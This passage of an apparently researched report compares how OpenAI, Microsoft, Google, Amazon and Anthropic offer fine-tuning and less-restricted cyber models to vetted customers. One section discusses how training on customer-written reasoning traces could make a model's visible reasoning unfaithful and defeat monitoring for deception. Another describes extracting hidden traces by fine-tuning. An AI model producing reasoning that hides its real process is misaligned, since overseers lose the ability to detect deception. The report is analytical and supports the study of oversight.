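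In May 2025 OpenAI opened the method to all verified organizations, but only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* announced that customers could fine-tune the company's reasoning models for the first time. It also reported that Accordance, a member of the earlier program, had improved its model's performance on tax and accounting work by 40%. OpenAI offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their training data.

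To verify an organization, someone on the account had to upload pictures of their ID and face. Greenblatt passed the check immediately, but one customer on OpenAI's forum thought handing over government ID was too risky. Training cost $100 an hour, and even customers who had spent $1,000 with OpenAI could start only four jobs a day by default. The service also handled only single exchanges, so customers could not train o4-mini on tasks that involved a conversation.

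The GPT-5 offer was much narrower. OpenAI's *Introducing AgentKit* (October 6, 2025) described it as a private beta that the company was refining with dozens of customers "before wider release". OpenAI never opened it to self-serve customers, and seven months later it began closing its fine-tuning platform.

When OpenAI shut down o4-mini and its tuned copies on October 23, 2026, self-serve customers lost the only reasoning model they could train. After that, they could train only older models that do not reason. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Terra as the replacement for tuned o4-mini, but OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune that model.

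Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own terms. At the end of May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 from preview to what it calls "gated" general availability. This brought stronger compliance guarantees and a service-level agreement, a contract about how reliably the service will run. But access is by invitation only, and interested customers have to contact their Microsoft account team.

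In its April guide, Microsoft advises customers to test their setup on o4-mini and then move to larger models. But GPT-5 was the only larger OpenAI model on Microsoft's list for reinforcement tuning, so customers without an invitation could not follow the second part of this advice.

OpenAI will remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from its own service on December 11, 2026. Microsoft's invited customers train the same version, but Microsoft sets its own retirement date, which was February 6, 2027 in a June 2026 schedule. Microsoft normally allows training at least until the base model retires, so these customers should be able to keep training it for eight weeks after OpenAI removes it.

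Microsoft did not say in that schedule how long tuned copies of GPT-5 would run. It promised to keep tuned copies of o4-mini and the GPT-4.1 family running for one year after their base models retire. If it treats GPT-5 the same way, tuned copies of GPT-5 will run until February 2028. OpenAI's own beta customers will probably lose their copies on December 11, since OpenAI usually shuts down tuned copies along with their base model and listed no exception for GPT-5.

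Under the June schedule, Microsoft accepted o4-mini training jobs only from existing customers after October 16, 2026. A new customer that starts in December without an invitation therefore can't train a closed OpenAI reasoning model through either OpenAI or Microsoft.

| Provider and model | Who could use reinforcement tuning | End date or current status |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o4-mini | Verified organizations, from May 2025 | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
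| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Dozens of customers in a private beta | Base model leaves December 11, 2026 |
| Microsoft, o4-mini | Any customer at first, then existing customers only | Tuned copies run until October 16, 2027 |
| Microsoft, GPT-5 | Invited customers | Base model retires February 6, 2027 |
| Google, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Any customer, from June 2026 | Public preview |

### Google trains reasoning models on answers alone

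Google has allowed supervised tuning of reasoning models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the larger model in its generation. In the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a customer reported running tuned copies of 2.5 Pro in a live service.

Google Cloud deals with the missing trace by leaving thinking tokens, its name for the reasoning steps, out of supervised training. In the clinic example, the model would train only on the question and the answer "18". The tuned model can still reason when someone uses it, but training does not check that its reasoning steps lead to the answers the customer wants.

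Customers can partly make up for this by using both methods. Google lets them follow supervised tuning with reinforcement tuning, and recommends this sequence for combining strict formatting with better reasoning. The clinic could use the first stage to teach the layout of a supply order and the second to reward correct quantities. The second stage might also restore useful steps that the first had discouraged.

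This combination became possible for Gemini 3.5 Flash in June 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Google opened reinforcement tuning of the model on June 15 and supervised tuning a week later, both as public previews. Customers can run reinforcement tuning with minimal or high thinking, so they can also train a copy that reasons very little.

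In August, Google listed only Gemini 3.5 Flash for reinforcement tuning. The feature was still a preview in the autumn, when Google Cloud added it to its web console. On November 20, Google Cloud made supervised tuning of the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available. Its notes for November 6 to 23 include no reinforcement tuning for that model and no tuning of any kind for the Gemini 4 models released that month.

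Google therefore offered supervised fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while OpenAI withheld it from its reasoning models. Gemini 4 may be a worse fit for training on answers alone. Two of its versions, Hydrogen and Neon, reject requests for minimal thinking, so a copy trained to answer at once would still have to reason each time. Google has not said that this is why it left them out.

### Accuracy, copying and monitoring

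Google comes closest to saying that accuracy is the problem. It recommends reinforcement tuning for improving models that reason "without degrading reasoning quality", which implies that other methods can make the reasoning worse, but it gives no figure for the loss. Writing for Microsoft, Frame (2025) said in *Fine-tuning at Ignite 2025* that planning over several steps and recovering from errors are hard to teach through demonstrations alone.

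OpenAI explained why it offered reinforcement fine-tuning for its reasoning models, but not why it mostly withheld supervised fine-tuning. In *12 Days*, OpenAI presented reinforcement fine-tuning as a way to improve these models on tasks with verifiable answers. When it launched its Pioneers program, in which its researchers work with selected companies, it said fine-tuning reasoning models took less data and effort. Its announcements of May and October 2025 do not mention supervised fine-tuning of these models.

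The accuracy argument justifies a warning better than a ban. A customer can compare its tuned copy with the original and discard it if it does worse. Customers who tuned GPT-4o also risked paying for a worse model, and OpenAI let them take that risk. Supervised tuning would have been reasonable for simple sorting tasks, where skipping the reasoning steps may barely reduce accuracy.

Microsoft's list also includes supervised tuning of gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published, which counts against a purely technical explanation. Anyone can run that model and record its full traces, so customers can obtain the steps missing from their data, and OpenAI has no hidden traces to protect. The different treatment of open and closed models thus fits both the accuracy explanation and a fear of copying.

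A developer might fear copying because full reasoning traces are useful for training a competing model. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the traces. Supervised fine-tuning could weaken that protection. A customer could write example answers that contain long, detailed working and train the model on them, so that it learns to show the reasoning it would normally hide. The customer could then train another model on the answers it produces.

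Reinforcement tuning doesn't prevent this, because a customer could still give higher scores to answers that show more working. The identity check is a more direct defence, since OpenAI learns who is running the jobs. OpenAI seems to have required the same check for access to summaries of its models' reasoning, since the forum customer who refused to provide ID complained of losing both features. This is consistent with OpenAI wanting to protect the traces, but it could also have wanted to identify its customers for other reasons, such as preventing misuse.

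In 2024, OpenAI also gave monitoring as a reason for hiding traces. If a trace shows how a model reached its answer, the developer can check it for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. OpenAI said this works only if it does not train the traces to follow its policies or please users. Customers who supplied their own traces might train the model's traces in this way, teaching it to write steps that look sensible but have little to do with how it reaches its answers.

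Keeping reasoning traces readable is a good reason not to accept traces from customers, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI chose reinforcement tuning. Reinforcement tuning also changes the traces, and it rewards any reasoning that leads to a high score, whether or not a person can follow it. Google's supervised tuning leaves the traces out of training, so it puts less direct pressure on them. A company concerned mainly with readable traces would have more reason to withhold reinforcement tuning than Google's kind of supervised tuning.

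## Why is some fine-tuning sold only through cloud providers?

Google fine-tunes its reasoning models for customers of Google Cloud, which rents computing to businesses. It ended fine-tuning through its simpler Gemini API in May 2025. Anthropic has sold fine-tuning of Claude only through Amazon. Microsoft advertised itself as the only company that would fine-tune GPT-4o for customers from April 2026.

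None of these companies has fully explained its arrangement. The best-supported reasons are Amazon's commercial deal with Anthropic and the promise that business data would stay inside the customer's own cloud account. Closer vetting of customers is a weak explanation, because the cloud companies asked little of most customers once a service was fully open.

### Claude on Amazon

AWS sells models from several developers through a service called Bedrock. Its first offer to fine-tune Claude resembled consulting. From early 2024, specialists from its Generative AI Innovation Center helped customers decide what the tuned model should do, how to measure success and how to use their own data. AWS said the specialists would also work with Anthropic's science team. Customers joined through their AWS account team, then used the finished model through Bedrock like any other model.

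AWS justified this approach by saying that tuning Claude for complex tasks required "deep AI expertise". But by July 2024, Anthropic was promising in *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that anyone could tune the model without deep technical expertise.

Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest Claude 3 model, below Sonnet and Opus. During the preview of its fine-tuning service, customers had to ask AWS to consider them, through their account team or a support ticket, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)*. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced that the service became generally available on November 1, 2024. Customers could then start a fine-tuning job themselves from Bedrock's website, with between 32 and 10,000 training examples.

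By then Haiku was well behind Anthropic's best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic’s Claude 3 Haiku model in Amazon Bedrock* suggested narrowing the gap by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3 Opus write the training examples for Haiku. Customers could thus give Haiku some of a larger model's skill at one task, but they could not train the larger model.

AWS offered the service only in its US West (Oregon) region, which would have been a problem for a hospital that had to keep its patients' notes in Europe.

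### Anthropic's safety claim and its moderation test

Anthropic said its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. It did not describe the technique in the announcement or give test results to support the claim.

The announcement did include a test of usefulness, in which Anthropic tuned Haiku to moderate comments on internet forums, including spotting insults, threats and explicit content. Accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%, which means about 4 errors per 1,000 comments instead of 185. Each query also used 85% fewer tokens.

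These are large gains for a small model, and tuning tends to help with tasks like sorting comments. But they are not evidence for the safety claim, because the test measured how well the tuned model recognized harmful text. A model can do that well and still be more likely to write such text itself.

Fine-tuning a model for moderation is also awkward for a provider that screens training data, because the examples have to contain insults and threats, the kind of material Microsoft's automatic scan looks for. If a training method really preserved a model's safe behaviour, a provider could accept such files with less worry.

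SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, reported that a tuned Claude raised positive feedback on its support agents' answers by 73% and improved performance measures for telecoms tasks by 37%. The company did not explain in its announcement how it measured either improvement.

### Can customers still tune a Claude model?

As of late 2026, no Claude model appears to be open to fine-tuning through a public service. When Amazon deepened its partnership with Anthropic in late 2024, it said AWS customers would get early access to fine-tuning on new Claude models, a benefit they would "uniquely enjoy" for a period after each release. The legal notice under the announcement listed early access to new features among the expectations that might not come true.

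At the end of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only in Oregon, although AWS no longer accepted new training jobs for it. The page also listed seven of Meta's Llama models and seven of Amazon's own.

According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, AWS classed Haiku as a "legacy" model in Oregon on March 10, 2026, and it does not allow new fine-tuning jobs on legacy models. Customers who already had a tuned copy could keep using it, though they risked losing access after 15 days without activity. Haiku reached end of life in Oregon on September 10.

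General access to Claude fine-tuning therefore lasted a little over 16 months and covered only Haiku, a model released in March 2024. The ordinary version of Haiku remained available in six other regions until November, but customers there could never fine-tune it.

Some private tuning may continue. AWS lets a customer and a model's developer agree to extend access to a retired model. Amazon's specialists have also kept working on custom models. Marlowe's *Custom Intelligence* describes two years of projects in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. If a newer Claude model were tuned under a private contract, the tuned copy would not appear on a public list.

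Anthropic has meanwhile let Amazon run Claude in more places. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on December 2 that customers could run Claude inside their own data centers, on equipment that AWS installs and operates to Anthropic's security requirements. It also announced a service for building agents. Neither product involves training Claude. In Shevlane's terms, Anthropic has widened the use of its models while keeping control of their modification.

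### Google's two channels

Google sells developers access to Gemini through the Gemini API and through Google Cloud. The Gemini API is simpler, and developers can start with little more than an API key. The Google Cloud service, called Vertex AI until April 2026 and now the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, is meant for businesses.

Fine-tuning ended on the Gemini API when Google retired Gemini 1.5 Flash-001, the last model there that supported it. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API* (2025) said that Vertex AI still offered fine-tuning and that Google planned to bring it back to the API. Google also asked developers to say on a forum whether they needed fine-tuning, but gave no reason for not offering it on a newer model in the API. The notice was still up in November 2025, six months after the retirement.

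An enterprise cloud customer who started the thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* was running tuned copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on June 17, 2026. The customer had no replacement because no Gemini 3 model was open to tuning yet.

On May 20, Google began what it called "limited support" for tuning Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. That spring, Dev_Team1 asked Google for access in *Allowlist request*. The developer was building a real-time interview service, had improved it as far as prompting allowed, and had a training file ready. Dev_Team1 was told to contact a sales representative or, failing that, to try another forum.

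Google opened tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash to all its cloud customers on June 22, five days after the planned shutdown of 2.5 Pro. The table uses dates from Google Cloud's release notes up to November 23, 2026.

| Model | General release in 2026 | Supervised fine-tuning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 7 | Limited May 20, public preview June 22, general October 19 |
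| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 19 | Public preview June 22, general October 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 21 | General October 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 21 | None announced |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 13 | None announced |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2 | General November 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 13 | None announced |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | None announced |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November 12 | None announced |
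| Gemini 4 Neon | November 18 | None announced |

The wait between a model's release and general access to tuning fell from 165 days for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 79 days for Gemini 3.8 Flash. As of November 23, Argon had been out for only 41 days, so it is too early to conclude that Google will keep Gemini 4 closed to tuning. Hydrogen may be the most likely to be opened to tuning, since Google built it for speed and efficiency and offers guidance on moving to it from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

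The lack of tunable Gemini 3 Pro models is stronger evidence of a limit. Customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in the Gemini 3 family Google opened only smaller Flash and Flash-Lite models to tuning. A customer with a tuned 2.5 Pro therefore had to move to a smaller class of model, although a newer Flash may well be better than an older Pro.

### Microsoft and GPT-4o

Microsoft can offer fine-tuning of OpenAI's models for longer than OpenAI does. In a post on February 26, 2026, davevoutila announced that existing customers could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini after Microsoft would normally have stopped offering it. Anyone else had until March 31 to become a fine-tuning customer for them. davevoutila invited newcomers to bring their training data and reuse the code they had written for OpenAI's service.

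That gave them 33 days, and the offer expired before many had a reason to take it. On May 7, more than five weeks after Microsoft's deadline, OpenAI told customers that it was winding down its own fine-tuning platform. Customers who started looking for another provider that day were too late to start training GPT-4o with Microsoft, but under the terms in the post they could still start training GPT-4.1 there.

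Microsoft promised to accept GPT-4o training jobs until at least "2026-09-31", presumably meaning September 30. Fine-tuned copies will run on Microsoft's service until March 31, 2027, about eleven weeks longer than on OpenAI's, where they stop on January 14, 2027.

The terms are better for GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, whose tuned copies get an extra year after the base models retire. Microsoft first announced extended support of this kind at its Build conference in 2025, a year before OpenAI's closure, so it did not create the policy to help OpenAI's customers. Microsoft said it extended support for GPT-4o to give popular models more "runway".

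### What a cloud company adds

A business that already uses AWS has an account, a contract and a way to pay. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* lists such advantages for ordinary use of Claude: staff sign in with their existing AWS credentials, AWS keeps an audit log, and the charges appear on the company's AWS invoice and count towards spending it has already committed to. For example, a firm that has committed to spend $1 million with AWS can spend part of that on Claude without a new budget.

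These advantages help a cloud company sell fine-tuning, but they do not explain why Anthropic sold it only through Amazon. AWS described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. By that account, neither Anthropic nor Google Cloud, which also sells Claude, offered such a service. Google's customers have contracts and invoices too, so something else must explain the difference.

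The clearest explanation is Amazon's multibillion-dollar investment in Anthropic. The late 2024 announcement presented fine-tuning as a benefit that only AWS customers would get for a time. It also made AWS Anthropic's main partner for training its models, using Amazon's own chips. This was the closest either company came to giving a public, commercial reason for offering fine-tuning only through AWS.

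Both companies also promoted data isolation. Anthropic told customers that their training data would stay in their AWS environment. AWS said Bedrock trains a separate copy of Haiku for each customer. An answer in the forum thread *Can you finetune any of the Claude models from Anthropic* quotes AWS's promise that it never shares fine-tuning data or custom models with outside model developers.

This benefits customers such as banks and hospitals. It also means that the model's developer cannot check the examples for signs of misuse, so the cloud company has to do any such checking. Anthropic's claim about its technique therefore mattered more than it would have if Anthropic's staff had been able to inspect the data.

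A developer can isolate customers' data without an outside cloud company. OpenAI promised customers control of their data when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on its own service. A partner like Amazon lets customers keep their data from the model's developer, which some may value. Google cannot offer that separation for Gemini because it is both the developer and the cloud company.

In late 2025, Google Cloud excluded supervised fine-tuning from the targets in its service-level agreements, so a customer could have an enterprise contract without any guarantee that the tuning service would work on a given day.

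The last advantage is serving capacity, the hardware that runs a tuned model after training. Before using a tuned Haiku, a customer had to buy Provisioned Throughput, AWS's name for capacity reserved for that customer. The customer paid for it even when few requests came in, so the developer didn't have to pay for rarely used copies. Google made reserved capacity for tuned models generally available on November 4, 2026, but customers don't have to buy it. Anthropic had good reason to want a partner with spare hardware, though it did not give this as a reason for selling through Amazon.

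### How closely the cloud companies check customers

Access was most restricted at first. Amazon's specialists chose which projects to take on, customers had to apply for the Haiku preview, and Google limited access to its first tuning of Gemini 3.1. The providers dropped these approvals when the services opened fully. Any AWS customer with the right permissions could then tune Haiku, and Google's June 2026 preview was open to cloud customers generally.

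The early limits look more like a way to ration access than to vet customers. Google referred Dev_Team1 to its sales team and asked nothing about the interview service, although software that helps judge job applicants could do harm if tuning made it unfair. AWS asked preview customers to choose "Bedrock" and "Models" from the menus of an ordinary support form.

Cloud services have detailed controls over who may start a fine-tuning job. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, a customer needs a cloud project, a place to store its training file and an account with permission to run the job. The customer can also encrypt the tuned model with its own key. These controls let a company decide which of its employees may train a model, but they don't help Google decide whether the company itself is trustworthy.

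A billing account identifies the paying customer, who may be several steps away from the person using the model. In November 2026, Google let resellers add an anonymous label to Gemini requests to show which of their users each request came from. If one user breaks the rules, Google can then act against that user instead of cutting off the reseller's whole project, but the reseller still has to know who the user is.

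Microsoft limited GPT-4o fine-tuning to customers who had started by March 31. That rule rewards loyalty and limits demand for an aging model, but it doesn't screen out careless customers. OpenAI's identity check for training o4-mini was more demanding than any of these requirements.

The July 2026 Bedrock list is further evidence that the cloud account was not the deciding safeguard. A customer could use the same account to tune five of Amazon's Nova models but none of Anthropic's newer ones. Any protection the account provided applied equally to both, so the developers' decisions explain the difference.

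### Nova Forge and Amazon's own models

Amazon went much further with its own models when it introduced the Nova Forge program in December 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from a finished model, but Nova Forge customers can start from a checkpoint, a copy of a Nova model saved partway through training, and mix their own data with data that Amazon has selected.

A model trained for a long time only on insurance documents may get worse at everything else. The mixing addresses this common problem. If, say, one document in five comes from the insurer and the other four from Amazon's general collection, the model keeps training on general material while it learns about insurance. The customer can therefore teach it far more than Haiku's limit of 10,000 examples allows.

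Amazon could offer this because it owned the models and needed no other developer's permission. It also had more to gain than Anthropic did, since Nova was less popular than Claude and customization was a selling point. A developer whose models already sell well has less need to take on the work and risk of letting customers retrain them.

*Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Amazon was withdrawing most of its flagship Nova models, including Premier and Omni, to concentrate on a single new one. Customers who build on a cloud company's own models therefore also risk losing access to them if the company changes its plans.

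Amazon released its new model, Ergo, on December 1 and published its weights. Amazon (2026) said customers wanted control over their AI, including the freedom to host a model themselves and train it further on their own data. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet*, contrasts this with closed models that other companies cannot fine-tune. Anthropic's current models fit that description, but not all closed models do, since Google had opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to tuning twelve days earlier.

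Customers who choose Ergo for its weights get a somewhat less capable model. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4 out of 100, compared with 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and scored slightly higher than the current ones on DeepSWE, a software benchmark.

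Most customers who tune Ergo will probably still rent a cloud company's machines. Its 1.1 trillion parameters take up 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte each, and training needs more. The Swiss hospital that tuned Mixtral on two graphics cards could not do the same with Ergo. But a customer that tunes Ergo on Amazon's servers can move the tuned model to another provider, which was never possible with Claude 3 Haiku.

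## What do vetted customers get that others do not?

Customers that a developer selects can get a model that the developer's staff train for a single customer on that customer's data, as Amazon's specialists did with Claude. They can also get a version of a model that refuses fewer requests, which the developer makes for a whole class of customers. Few companies ever had a model of their own, but less restricted versions spread quickly in 2026, mostly for computer security. OpenAI alone has approved 2,000 organizations to use them.

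These versions are a poor replacement for fine-tuning. They let approved customers do work that the developer would otherwise block, but customers can't use them to teach a model anything.

### Custom models at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI announced a custom model program in which a dedicated group of its researchers would train a model for one customer's field. By April 2024 it had added a lighter option called assisted fine-tuning. OpenAI staff helped the customer prepare data and build tests, and they used training settings and large-scale adapter methods that the self-serve service did not offer. OpenAI described the kinds of organization that would benefit but published no entry conditions with the announcement.

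SK Telecom, which also tuned Claude through Amazon, spent several weeks with OpenAI tuning GPT-4 for customer service in Korean. The tuned model's conversation summaries were 35% better in quality than ordinary GPT-4's, and it was 33% more accurate at recognizing what callers wanted. Satisfaction scores rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. OpenAI did not give the original scores behind the two percentages, so the satisfaction result is the easiest to interpret.

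For a fully custom model, OpenAI changed earlier stages of training too. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, had already tried prompting, retrieval and ordinary fine-tuning. OpenAI then trained a model on the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of case law and other legal material, and used lawyers' feedback to shape its answers. Lawyers preferred its answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time, and factual responses increased by 83%. If the 83% refers to the share of responses that were factual, GPT-4's share was at most about 55%, since a higher share would have grown past 100%. So GPT-4 was probably a weak starting point for case law.

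In the announcement, OpenAI gave no price and set no fixed minimum for data, but it said successful customers often had millions of examples or billions of tokens. At the GPT-4 rate in the experimental access program, $90 per million training tokens, one pass through 10 billion tokens would cost $900,000, excluding the cost of the researchers' time.

It is unclear whether the custom models program still exists. In May 2026, OpenAI added a notice to the top of the 2024 announcement that it was closing its fine-tuning platform, but the notice did not mention custom models. Since OpenAI also offered GPT-5 tuning privately to a few customers, a large company may still be able to arrange fine-tuning privately.

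### Filters and trained refusals

A security team may have to attack its own server to find out whether it is vulnerable. A request for attack code looks much the same from that team as from a criminal, so developers block many of these requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models.

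A model can refuse a request because of its training, or a classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests, can block it. A developer can switch off the classifier for one customer without changing the model's weights. To remove a trained refusal, the developer usually has to train the model further, which produces a separate version.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often four versions of the company's models completed advanced security requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

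| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the usual filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the filters removed for approved users | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, separately trained | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, separately trained | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, so nearly all the refusals came from the model. But OpenAI chose these requests because they were difficult, and filters matter more in routine defensive work. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), ordinary GPT-5.5 would not write a demonstration attack for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. GPT-5.5 with reduced filters wrote it but refused to try it on a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program for attacking the live site and tested it by breaking into a vulnerable test service.

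A more permissive model is not always more skilled. OpenAI said it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive. GPT-5.6-Cyber also received training in specialized skills, and it beat GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks. It did worse than Sol at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to shorter, less detailed reports.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on May 7, 2026, the same day it told customers it was winding down fine-tuning. It was therefore still training special versions of its newest model for customers, but it controlled the training.

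### OpenAI's Daybreak program

OpenAI began its program for defenders in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). The program is now part of Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some of OpenAI's general models. Daybreak Red adds the Cyber models and covers more of the newest general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which keeps its standard safeguards for Blue customers.

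Individuals can apply only for Blue. According to OpenAI, they need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small physical device used to log in. Organizations may have to describe their security skills, their planned work and the account they will use. They need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialized model, even if they already have Red.

Under OpenAI's published terms, customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into products for outsiders. OpenAI monitors their use, and approval does not include zero data retention, under which the developer keeps no copy of requests and answers. Customers cannot secure a place by signing a large contract.

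Security firms that serve clients have a different route, a partner program that lets them use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). OpenAI says the partner keeps control of the model and its clients do not get direct access.

### Anthropic's Mythos

Anthropic started with a much smaller group, giving Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to the members of Project Glasswing, its program for protecting important software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) counted about 40 organizations, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* counted about 50, with about 150 more to follow. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. In later testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack exploiting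 an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

In June, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 was for everyone, with classifiers that passed risky requests about security, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, and only approved customers could use it.

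The current pair, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, also share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so Mythos is a less filtered version of Fable rather than a separately trained model. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards.

Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic runs a similar program for life scientists.

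| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team | Authorized attacks on systems to test them, writing attack code | Organizations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | Up to 25 |

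Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For Red Team access, an organization must attest that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. It also has to supply evidence of its work, such as a testing accreditation or a redacted report.

Anthropic requires customers in the program to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, though some are exempt. For Mythos models, it normally retains the data for 30 days. At every level, it forbids extortion, election interference and attacks that knock services offline. It aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions.

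### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its program on September 2, 2026. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) reported more than 650 partners. Google gave priority to governments, operators of essential services such as hospitals and phone networks, and companies whose technology many others depend on.

Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*. Partners may analyse malware, reverse-engineer software and simulate attacks that the owner has authorized. They may give access only to their own security, incident response or testing staff, must track how those staff use it, and may not share or sell it.

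The program began with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. By late November, Google Cloud also offered approved customers "cyber-permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon, under separate contract terms. The cyber-permissive version of Neon became available five days after the ordinary version.

When Google Cloud announced these versions, it did not say whether it had trained them separately or only loosened their filters. Flynn credits the combination of Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and fixing flaws, with "specialized reasoning". That suggests extra training but does not prove it.

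### A permissive model compared with a tuned one

These programs overlap little with fine-tuning. Security staff at the hospital that wanted discharge notes in its own style could apply to use a permissive model to look for flaws in the patient records system, but its doctors still could not train the model on their old notes.

Fine-tuning customers supply examples of the behaviour they want, whereas trusted-access customers prove their identity and describe their purpose to get a change in behaviour that the developer has already chosen. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* application form describes the customer's request as a "safeguards adjustment".

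The programs also offer model behavior that self-serve fine-tuning was supposed to prevent. OpenAI blocks a tuned copy if it gives too many harmful answers, so a firm that trained GPT-4o on its own attack code might have paid for a copy it could not use. With Daybreak Red, the same firm can get a model that OpenAI has deliberately made more willing to write such code.

Trusted access could replace fine-tuning for a security firm whose needs match the developer's training. Jared Atkinson, the technology chief of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's August announcement that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of occasional effort. This is a customer's endorsement, not a controlled test, but the benefit is plausible, and SpecterOps did not have to prepare any training data to get it.

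Google had announced no fine-tuning for any Gemini 4 model by November 23, so a Fairwind partner could not train the permissive versions on its own examples. A firm with its own way of ranking flaws would still have to explain it in every prompt.

Trusted-access customers have an easier time when a model is retired. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, less than nine months after introducing it. Trusted-access customers can move to a newer Cyber model and lose little, because they have no fine-tuning of their own to redo.

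### Are the programs fair to small firms?

Glasswing's partners included Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). So companies that could already afford large security teams got the strongest tool before smaller companies with similar software to protect.

OpenAI took a more open position in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It said it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and announced it was expanding its program to thousands of verified individuals. Individuals still can't apply for the most permissive models, so a self-employed tester who qualifies only for Blue may have to compete for work with firms that have Red.

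Anthropic lets small testing firms qualify for Red Team consideration, but they must meet more conditions than established firms. An established firm can qualify with a single proof, such as a recognized accreditation. A firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with security certifications and provide recent evidence of its work.

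The companies' main reply is that small organizations can get the results without access to the model. In May, Anthropic told Glasswing partners that they could generally share findings, tools and code with others. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer a model directly. It therefore let customers on its Enterprise plan scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product that returns only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. It also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

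After attacks on water systems, OpenAI offered US states and water utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical help. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with Google's public models. These offers help organizations that want to protect their own systems, but they are much less useful to a small firm that tests other organizations' systems for a living, because its staff need to direct the model themselves.

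### How clear are the admission rules?

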